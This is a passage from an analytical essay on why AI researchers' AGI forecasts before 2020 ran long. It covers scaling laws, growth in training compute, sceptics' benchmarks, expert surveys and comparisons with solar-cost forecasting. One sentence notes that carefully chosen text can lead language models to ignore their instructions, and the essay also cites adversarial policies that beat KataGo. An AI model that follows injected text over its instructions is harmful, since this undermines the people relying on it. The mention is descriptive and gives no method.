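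*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, explained why such a test tends to come late. While computers are weak, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. A general method that would eventually win looks worst at that stage, so it attracts little money, and nobody runs it at the size where it would succeed. Appeals to future computing power then sound like wishful thinking. gwern thought this trap was almost unavoidable, and asked which graph a careful person should have believed.

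If he is right, failures of small networks were weak evidence about AGI, because they were likely on any timeline. Treating them as proof that deep learning could not lead to AGI would have repeated the funders' overreaction to Minsky and Papert's proof about perceptrons. But in 2019 nobody had shown that scale would fix these failures. The evidence therefore justified real doubt about deep learning and substantial probability on late dates, but not near-certainty that AGI was decades away.

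### What became of the limits

The failure to combine familiar words did not last. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave a large language model 14 worked examples and had it break each SCAN command into simpler ones. The model got at least 99% right, even on the long commands that the networks of 2017 had failed. Scale was necessary but not enough, since the same model got only about 16% of the long commands right with more ordinary prompting. SCAN may also have been in the model's training data, because the dataset had been public for years.

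Today's language models also have no trouble with sentences about doctors who saw lawyers. The premise about scale was therefore mostly wrong for the language experiments, but larger networks were only part of the change, because developers also changed the models' design, their training data and the way people prompt them.

Neural networks can still fail on inputs designed to mislead them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played badly by ordinary standards. Similarly, carefully chosen text can lead language models to ignore their instructions.

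Reinforcement learning improved but remained erratic. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan described, with methods that needed less data and agents that could cope with unfamiliar settings. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a good result from a single random seed is not evidence. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that five runs on a simple task, making a simulated aircraft hover, gave widely scattered results although they differed only in their seeds. The runs used one of the algorithms that Henderson and colleagues had tested nine years earlier.

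Developers found a way around much of this difficulty. Irpan had suggested using reinforcement learning only as a finishing step, so that a program would start with sensible behaviour instead of random behaviour. Companies now train language models in roughly this way, first on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still needs a lot of practice when it starts from nothing, but this matters less if developers rarely use it that way. Irpan later shortened his AGI timeline.

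Chollet's puzzles stayed hard for AI longer than the language tests did. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version in July 2026. In March 2026, the foundation had released ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at release was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

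The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison and does not claim that Astra is AGI. The scores also do not settle the question Chollet raised, because Astra learned from far more material than any person could read and may not have acquired its skill at new puzzles efficiently. But his test was supposed to be hard for systems that relied on training alone, and it stayed hard for less time than a forecast of several decades would suggest.

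Language models still don't learn on the job as a new employee does, because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them, though developers can store notes for them to read later. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no AI system with an "ongoing existence", in which no day merely repeats another, would reach the level of a mouse before 2030, and in mid-2026 he still counted that prediction as open.

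His predictions about robots and cars have held up best:

| Prediction in January 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's account in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
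| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as a product | No laboratory demonstration |

The taxis also show that reliability is still a problem, though in a different form. Waymo's cars work well most of the time, but Brooks reports that they depend on several groups of people, including remote staff who tell a car what to do when it is stuck. He also reports that the company stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents.

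Brooks scored himself, and "no earlier than" predictions are easy for a pessimist to get right. He had also founded robotics companies and knew this area unusually well. His predictions about language and deep learning were less successful. He expected that no laboratory would demonstrate a chatbot before 2023 that could keep track of a long conversation without falling into recognisable patterns. ChatGPT was in public use by the end of 2022, though it is debatable whether it met both conditions. The systems that came to dominate AI after 2020 were larger deep networks, not a replacement for deep learning.

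AI systems have since mostly overcome the limits in language and abstract puzzles, which matter for both AGI and HLMI. Progress has been slowest in physical work, so a sceptic in 2019 who argued from robotics had a stronger case for a long wait for HLMI than for AGI.

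## 2017 to early 2020: scaling results and who extrapolated them

Before 2020, several groups had measured how a network's average error changes with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable weights that set its size). Nobody had tested whether scale would fix the failures that sceptics pointed to, but these results are the best argument that experts should have shortened their forecasts before then.

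### How error falls with scale

In December 2017 a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu published an experiment that had taken about 50 years of processor time, spread over many chips. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, chose leading networks for translation, next-word prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained each one on a small part of its data, then on about twice as much, and so on, and looked for the best network size at each step. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

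error = a × (amount of data)⁻ᵇ

On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and b is its steepness. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10⁻ᵇ, so the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured imply these reductions:

| Task | b | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
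| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |

Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole error line but left its slope unchanged. This matters for AGI forecasts because many researchers expected a long wait for new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will arrive. Hestness and colleagues had found a kind of progress that developers could predict and that needed only more data and larger networks.

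But language, which seems closest to general intelligence, improved the most slowly. With an exponent of 0.066, halving the error in next-word prediction would take about 39,000 times as much data. A reader in 2017 could reasonably have found that discouraging.

Earlier work had pointed to the power laws. Hestness and colleagues cited a 2001 language experiment that seemed to show one, and a 2016 speech recognition paper whose lead author was Dario Amodei. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several more studies that had found them. Much of this evidence, though, was in papers that few people would have read for clues about AGI.

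In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported much more detailed measurements for language. They worked mostly at OpenAI, and they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they gave a network enough data and chose the best size for each computing budget C, its loss L followed this law:

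L(C) = (C₀ / C)⁰·⁰⁵

C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Increasing it a hundredfold cuts the loss by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

The loss measures how badly the network predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 3 means that the network typically gave the right word a probability of about 5%. A tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss to 2.67 and raise the typical probability to about 7%.

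That is a small gain for ten times the compute, but it was remarkably regular. The law held while compute grew by a factor of about a hundred million, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation from it. They also found that larger networks needed fewer examples to reach the same loss, which weakened the complaint that deep learning required impractical amounts of data.

### How fast computing power was growing

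To turn such a law into a forecast, one also has to know how much compute developers will use. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (May 2018) estimated how many operations developers had used to train a selection of well-known systems. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) attributes the work to Amodei and Hernandez. For AlexNet, they multiplied the speed of its two graphics chips by the five and a half days of training and by the share of that speed they thought the chips had delivered.

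Training compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, following Moore's law for computer hardware, it would have grown sevenfold. It grew faster mostly because researchers had learned to use many chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

Anyone who based a long timeline on hardware should have taken the new rate into account. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thought AGI would need a training run 1,000 times larger than the largest yet. That is about ten doublings, which take 20 years under Moore's law but less than three years at the new rate. The typical respondent to the 2016 survey already believed that cheaper computing had driven much of AI's recent progress, so many experts had a reason to treat this evidence as relevant.

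OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959. Until 2012, the compute used to train systems had doubled about every two years, and the AI winters had little effect on that rate. The data exclude expert systems, which used hand-written rules, and the older estimates could be off by a factor of ten. Still, the data were a reason to doubt that another collapse in funding would stop progress in machine learning.

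### Who bet on scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the historical argument for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, then progress levelled off, and eventually someone did better with a general method that used far more computation. The general method was search in chess, learning from data in speech recognition and vision, and both in Go.

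Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as though computing power would stay the same. It changes little over a typical project but grows greatly over a slightly longer period. Lake, Ullman and others wanted machines to start with some knowledge of the world, but Sutton argued that developers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such knowledge.

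Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives good reason to doubt that researchers had to understand the mind before they could build AGI. It is less useful for predicting when AGI would arrive. All its examples come from fields where methods that relied on computation had already outperformed those built on human knowledge, and Sutton notes that Go took twenty years longer than chess. But Sutton had worked in AI since before the second winter, and the lesson he drew from the field's history was about which methods to trust, not how long AGI would take.

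OpenAI made the largest practical bet on language. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word of web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for several coherent paragraphs. It could also attempt translation and summaries without being trained for either, though much less well than specialised systems.

In 2018 Greg Brockman, then one of OpenAI's leaders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the growth in training compute to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware. Amodei was an author of both the 2018 analysis and the 2020 scaling laws. So a small group was openly extrapolating, but they published work on compute, loss and methods without giving a date for AGI.

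Ryan Carey tried to connect the trend with AGI in a guest post for AI Impacts, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). He asked when the largest training run would use as much computation as a human brain does in 18 years. On the middle estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, this would happen in about 3.5 years if the trend continued. On Moravec's much lower estimate, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself, had already passed that point. On the highest estimate, it would not happen for decades.

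The highest of those estimates is more than 300 billion times the lowest, so the comparison could support almost any timeline. Carey argued informally for a wait of more than six years. AlphaGo Zero came about six years after AlexNet, and he suggested asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero had been to AlexNet. Anyone who thought AGI was further away should expect to wait more than six years.

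### Why the growth in compute had to slow

The same figures also supported long timelines. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. With a doubling every 3.4 months, five years contain 17.6 doublings, so at constant hardware prices the largest run in 2023 would cost

$10 million × 2¹⁷·⁶ ≈ $2 trillion

That was about a tenth of the annual output of the United States. Carey assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every four to twelve years, but the cost of the largest run would still rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach $20 billion, his guess at the most a company could spend, in about four years, and $200 billion, comparable to the Manhattan Project as a share of the economy, in five or six. Even with much better specialised chips, he did not think the trend could last more than about ten years.

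A defender of long forecasts could also argue that if much of the progress since 2012 came from a rapid rise in spending, it was a poor guide to progress after spending levelled off. Under Kaplan's law, halving the loss requires twenty doublings of compute, which would take less than six years at the 2018 rate but forty years at the rate of Moore's law. Someone who accepted every scaling result but expected the spending boom to end could therefore still have forecast AGI around 2060.

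The argument has a gap, though, because training runs would be much larger by the time the boom ended. Under Carey's lower limit for private companies, the largest run could grow another 7,000-fold in under four years. At the pace of Moore's law, that growth would take more than 25 years. So a forecaster who thought compute was the main obstacle should have moved her AGI date about two decades earlier, even if the trend broke when Carey expected, provided that companies kept paying for runs of that size. This reasoning didn't apply to forecasters who thought the main obstacle was missing ideas.

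The growth estimate itself turned out to be too high. Researchers who later collected data on many more systems estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Part of the difference may come from selection, because OpenAI had deliberately chosen results that used a lot of compute for their time. Growth may also have slowed after 2018. The revised rate changes the cost calculation enormously:

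| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Cost of a $10 million run after five years, at constant hardware prices | Time for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 200,000-fold | $2 trillion | 2.8 years |
| 5.7 months | 1,500-fold | $15 billion | 4.7 years |
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 6-fold | $57 million | 20 years |

Carey thought a large company could spend fifteen billion dollars, and falling hardware prices would lower the cost further. The correction therefore removed much of the reason to expect growth to stop within a few years. It also meant that any given amount of compute would be reached later than the 2018 trend implied, but still far sooner than under Moore's law.

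Developers have since kept up roughly this revised pace. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including experiments and final training runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

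Carey called Brockman's five-year prediction bold, and he was right to doubt it given what was known in 2018, when nobody had the corrected figure. But OpenAI had stated how it chose its systems, so a careful reader could have suspected that typical growth was slower and might last longer.

### Lower loss and useful ability

Even with unlimited money, a forecaster had to judge how a lower loss would affect a model's abilities. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to find out whether it would improve performance on useful language tasks. They thought smooth improvement could hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth does not indicate which technologies produced it. This could support either short or long forecasts, since nobody knew which abilities would appear or how far the loss would have to fall first.

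The percentages may also understate the gains. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues speculated that the unavoidable part might be about 1.7. If a network's loss is 2.6, a tenfold increase in compute lowers it to about 2.3, a drop of only 11%, but the avoidable part would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, or by about a third. If the remaining avoidable loss comes mostly from failing to understand what a text means, each tenfold increase should matter more than the one before.

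However, the law could not hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it would conflict with their law for data at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). AlphaGo Zero had already used about 1,900, though to learn Go rather than model language. So the measurements alone did not justify extrapolating the law to AGI. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats such laws as local descriptions of data rather than universal theorems.

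Scaling curves also could not show whether larger networks would cope with new combinations of familiar words. GPT-2 was better evidence, because writing coherent paragraphs requires a network to combine words in ways it has not seen. A sceptic could reply that GPT-2 also repeated and contradicted itself, and that a very good imitator would write fluently too.

The invented forecaster described earlier would put the chance of AGI within twenty years at about 7% if she was 95% sure that scale would not remove the failures, and at about 19% if she was only 70% sure. To move her from the first estimate to the second, this evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 8, enough to raise her odds that scale would remove the failures from 1:19 to 3:7.

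The scaling curves were probably not that strong as evidence. Most critics would have expected average error to keep falling whether or not the deeper failures went away, so the curves were nearly as likely in either case. If she gave the curves and GPT-2 together a likelihood ratio of 2, her estimate would rise only from 7% to 9%. People who already thought compute was the main obstacle to AGI had a much better case for a large revision. The others had reason to shorten their forecasts somewhat and hold them less confidently.

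### Why experts would go on saying "far off"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that experts would keep giving long forecasts whatever the evidence. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay. The essay's title refers to experiments in which students sat in a room that filled with smoke. Students who were alone usually reported the smoke, but those sitting with calm companions rarely did. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, and Yudkowsky thought no event would do the same for AGI.

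Yudkowsky found that leading researchers gave three reasons for long timelines in their articles: they did not know how to build AGI with current methods, they found even current results very hard to achieve, and they saw every day how stupid their systems were. He argued that all three would probably still be true shortly before AGI arrived. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

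The second reason also left out improvements in tools. Yudkowsky asked how many years earlier the whole field would have struggled to do what one graduate student could now do in a week with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier always find their work difficult, because they move on to harder problems as soon as the old ones become easy.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that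 the long forecasts did not come from any model of progress, and that the panelists had mainly wanted to discourage hype.

This is close to the winter hypothesis, and he mentioned bad feelings about AI winters as one of the barriers to saying that AGI might be near. But most of his argument would apply to any technology, and he offered only anecdotes as evidence of what researchers privately believed. The panelists may have hesitated simply because it can be easier to judge that a large project will take decades than to name one small task that nobody will finish in two years.

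His historical cases are also a biased sample. Flight and nuclear power both succeeded soon after someone called them distant, but other technologies stayed distant for as long as people said they would. A reader of the essay replied with the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the roll that succeeds, so someone who says "twenty more" every time is reasoning correctly. An expert who always puts AGI fifty years away could also be reasoning correctly, as long as she has no evidence that the yearly chance of AGI is changing.

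The scaling results were evidence of that kind, but Yudkowsky did not anticipate them. He thought AlphaGo had shown that existing methods were more general than expected, but considered it obvious that AlphaGo's method would not scale to AGI. He also did not argue for an early date. He thought nobody could forecast AGI's arrival more than a year or two ahead, which counts against confident forecasts, whether long or short. The 2016 survey's combined forecast was less confident than the panel, since it included a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years.

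### What researchers forecast in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from the 2018 editions of the two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used. The team contacted 2,652 people and got usable forecasts from 296. Most answered in September and October 2019, after GPT-2, Sutton's essay and the analysis of training compute, but before Kaplan's scaling laws. A technical error had left out some questions, so part of the sample answered a corrected version in March 2020.

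Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also asked the 2016 respondents the original HLMI question again. They could match the two answers for 49 people, which gave researchers their first chance to see how the same experts' forecasts had changed.

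| Date with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level or human-level machine intelligence, different respondents | 2058 | 2060 |
| HLMI, the same 49 respondents | 2062 | 2076 |
| AI writes a *New York Times* bestselling novel | 2059 | 2034 |

The 2016 figure is 2058 here rather than 2061 because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently. Neither the difference between 2058 and 2060 nor the shift among the 49 was statistically significant. A sample that small could easily miss a real change, so the result does not show that individual forecasts had stayed the same, but it gives no sign that they had become shorter.

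The new respondents' date looks more pessimistic once the definitions are compared. They were asked about 90% of tasks instead of all of them, and machines didn't have to be cheaper, which should have produced an earlier date. Either the experts of 2019 expected slower progress than those of 2016, or they paid little attention to the exact definition. It is hard to tell which, because wording strongly affected the answers in 2016.

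Under Davidson's rule for counting failed years, the forecast date moves two years later for every year that passes. Between the surveys, that would have moved it about seven years, from 2058 to 2065. The new respondents' date was only two years later, as if they had seen some progress but not enough to make the date earlier. The 49 moved theirs 14 years later, more than the rule implies, although with so few people this may be chance.

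The forecasts for narrower milestones did change. The predicted date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved 25 years earlier, and respondents also expected AI to assemble LEGO and compose a hit song sooner. Zhang and colleagues suggested that progress in language models such as BERT might explain the change for novels. Researchers were therefore willing to revise some forecasts substantially in three years, which counts against a general reluctance to make large revisions.

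The evidence fits better with a reluctance specific to human-level AI, as the winter hypothesis predicts. But it also fits the view that the forecasts were sound, because someone can learn that machines will soon write well and still think that other abilities are decades away. Supporting the winter hypothesis would require showing that past failures, rather than the abilities respondents thought were missing, made them reluctant to conclude that human-level AI was near.

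Another, simpler possibility is that few respondents knew the scaling results or had thought about what they implied. Those who had not seen the results could not have been underreacting to them. Hestness and colleagues wrote mainly for engineers who wanted to plan data collection and find faults in their networks, so a specialist in statistics or robotics had no professional need to read their paper. The one result that stated the scaling law for language in terms of compute had not yet appeared.

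The survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could have done so by showing the compute trend and the power laws to a random half of the respondents. If that half had given earlier dates than the rest, ignorance of this evidence would have been a large part of the reason for the long forecasts. If not, it would still have been unclear whether those experts had good reasons to discount the evidence.

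Not knowing the evidence would explain the forecasts but not fully excuse them, because by late 2019 a diligent reader could have found the power laws, the growth in compute and GPT-2's writing within a few days. The same reader could also have found Carey's cost calculation and the failures on SCAN and HANS. A median around 2060 was still defensible for someone who thought essential ideas were missing, but hard to justify for anyone who believed hardware was the main limit.

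## 1980 to 2020: how experts forecast other fast-improving technologies

If experts are generally slow to believe in rapid progress, AI researchers could have made long forecasts even if there had been no AI winters. Energy is a good field for checking whether they are, because forecasters have published dated figures for decades and anyone can compare them with later costs and capacity.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

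The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments and publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*, which policymakers around the world use. In 2000 it expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020, according to an article on Energy Bulletin. The actual figure was more than 700 gigawatts, about forty times as much.

Auke Hoekstra, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared 13 of the IEA's outlooks with what happened. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), he found that every outlook since 2002 had assumed that the solar sector would barely grow or would shrink. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then assumed that annual installations would stay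 at about that level.

The baseline scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook had annual solar installations declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Installations grew instead, and the IEA kept revising its forecasts upwards. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the IEA's forecast for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier, when it expected the pandemic to do more damage.

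Even a sound forecaster can revise in the same direction many times, and the 13 outlooks were not 13 separate tests, since they all concerned the same boom. But the IEA had a much easier task than an AI researcher trying to decide what AlexNet meant for AGI. It updated its installation figures every year and still assumed that the growth was about to stop.

One defence is that the outlooks contain scenarios rather than predictions. The main scenario covered only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so it left out any later subsidies. But according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated renewable energy, especially solar.

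The study behind that article covered all the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that their projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020* found that the agency had been too optimistic about nuclear capacity and tended to favour futures that caused little disruption to the fossil fuel industry. This looks more like status-quo bias than a general distrust of technology.

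### Costs that were supposed to stop falling

Forecasters made a similar mistake about costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, the models of energy, economy and climate that inform the UN's climate panel. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a cost of $100 would fall to $77 at the average projected rate, but to $20 at the actual rate.

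The teams published these projections in 2014, although they started from 2010, so some of the fall had already happened. Their models commonly included a rule that should have helped. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, treats cost as a power law of the total amount produced so far:

cost = a × (total production)⁻ᵇ

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Wright's law says that a technology's cost falls as a power of cumulative production, which is the same form as the scaling laws for neural networks.

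But the modellers limited how fast solar power could spread and set "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. They did this because lower costs in these models lead to more construction, which lowers costs further, and without some limit the result can be an implausibly sudden boom. Way and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for the floors, and real costs had repeatedly fallen below them. These limits all made the projections more pessimistic about solar power. A forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law without such limits turned out to be far more accurate, so a better method was available at the time.

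In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir explains experts' caution by saying that they risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. Under the winter hypothesis, AI researchers had a similar fear of ridicule, but solar experts seem to have had it without the memory of an AI winter.

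Forecasters also underestimated how quickly battery prices would fall. According to pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries*, lithium-ion prices fell from $450 per kilowatt-hour to about $175 by 2020, while the most optimistic projections were still at about $250. Most of the 2050 forecasts it compares are between $60 and $360, though some developers were already bidding $60 or less for near-term projects. The magazine serves the solar industry and has some interest in this story, but researchers make the same criticism of solar and battery cost forecasts in *Clean technology cost projections* (2025).

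| Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 18 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2020 | 2000 | More than 700 gigawatts in 2020, and more than 2,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Annual solar installations decline steadily until 2035 | 2018 | Installations had grown several-fold by 2025 |
| Solar system costs fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020 (average projection) | 2014 | They fell by 15% a year |
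| Batteries cost about $250 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (most optimistic projections) | 2010s | About $175 |

### Experts against simple formulas

These comparisons don't show whether the experts were at fault, because the booms they missed may have been impossible to foresee. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used six energy technologies for which they had actual costs and earlier expert forecasts, which included a middle estimate and a range of possible costs. They also made forecasts from past data using four statistical models. Some models extended the trend over time, as Moore's law does, and others used Wright's law. They then checked all the forecasts against costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts began.

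The formulas' ranges, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the real cost, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an institute that took part, the formulas' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both the experts' and the formulas' forecasts tended to be too high for five of the six.

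Concern for reputation and memories of failure can't bias a formula, so if a formula also predicts progress that is too slow, some of the experts' error must have come from progress that was faster than its past trend. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and changes in society and markets caused this faster progress. The experts still did worse than the formulas, so bias may explain some of their error, but less than you would infer from the IEA's record alone.

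The test is also small. The six technologies belong to related industries, so one boom in clean energy could have moved most of their costs together. Meng and colleagues do not claim that formulas beat experts in most cases.

Giving too narrow a range is a different fault from pessimism. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident about the future cost and performance of technologies, and that too many outcomes fall outside the ranges they give. An AI researcher with this fault would give too little probability to both very early and very late dates for AGI.

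Experts do revise their forecasts when they are surprised. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists had lowered their cost forecasts since an earlier survey, partly because costs had fallen over the previous five years. Zhang and colleagues found that AI researchers also revised their forecasts, bringing forward the date for a machine-written bestseller by 25 years.

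### How far to trust a trend

A forecaster who decides to extend a trend needs to know how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked this out for the cost of a technology. They treated the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average change per year, and n is a random shock. For solar panels μ was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage of materials pushes the cost up one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher level. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus μ times τ.

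Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster has to estimate μ from limited data. A small error in μ grows with every year of the forecast. In the simplest version, leaving out a correction for small samples, the typical error is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. With five such changes, the error is 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. So a forecast for twenty years ahead is typically about nine times as far off, on the logarithmic scale, as one for next year.

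Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation by choosing past dates and forecasting from the six years of data before each one. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics and Japanese beer. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, much as the theory predicted once they allowed for shocks in neighbouring years tending to be similar. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant bias in either direction. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied.

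Extending a trend was therefore a good default, and anyone who expected the trend to stop immediately needed a specific reason. The method also gives a reasonable range of outcomes. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond's figures imply a middle forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

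Technologies that improve faster are also harder to predict. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, but the yearly deviations from that trend were about as large as the trend. If AI is similar, rapid progress is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates for AGI as well as earlier ones.

Moore's law, a forecast of exponential growth, proved accurate. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that the chip industry used it to plan research, so the forecast may have helped to make itself true. The paper also explains that such a trend can last for decades because new techniques take over from old ones. Each technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

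This may explain why specialists underestimate long trends. An engineer who knows a technique well can correctly see that it is near its limit, while the overall trend continues by other means. The sceptics who tested deep networks before 2020 were in a similar position.

### Misjudging exponential growth

People also have trouble imagining exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed subjects exponential growth in numbers and graphs and asked them to extend it by intuition. In some versions of the task, two thirds of the subjects gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth did not help.

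For example, the tenth number in the series 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 is 59,049. Someone who adds 162, the size of the last step, five more times gets 1,053, less than 2% of the right answer.

Exponential growth bias is a third possible cause of long forecasts, alongside the AI winters and the reluctance to revise beliefs, which Edwards studied. It doesn't depend on bad memories, and people with this bias may underestimate growth while believing they are extending the trend. It probably affects quick survey answers more than energy modellers' forecasts, because the modellers use equations rather than intuition. Their error came from the limits they imposed on those equations.

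A respondent asked for a date for HLMI had no series of numbers to extend. Although AI researchers understand exponential curves and many work with logarithmic graphs, she may have assumed a steady pace of progress, the equivalent of adding 162 each time.

### Technologies that disappointed

Experts have also been far too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. Nuclear and solar power both appeared in the 1950s. Solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper by 2013, while the cost of nuclear electricity generally doubled or tripled.

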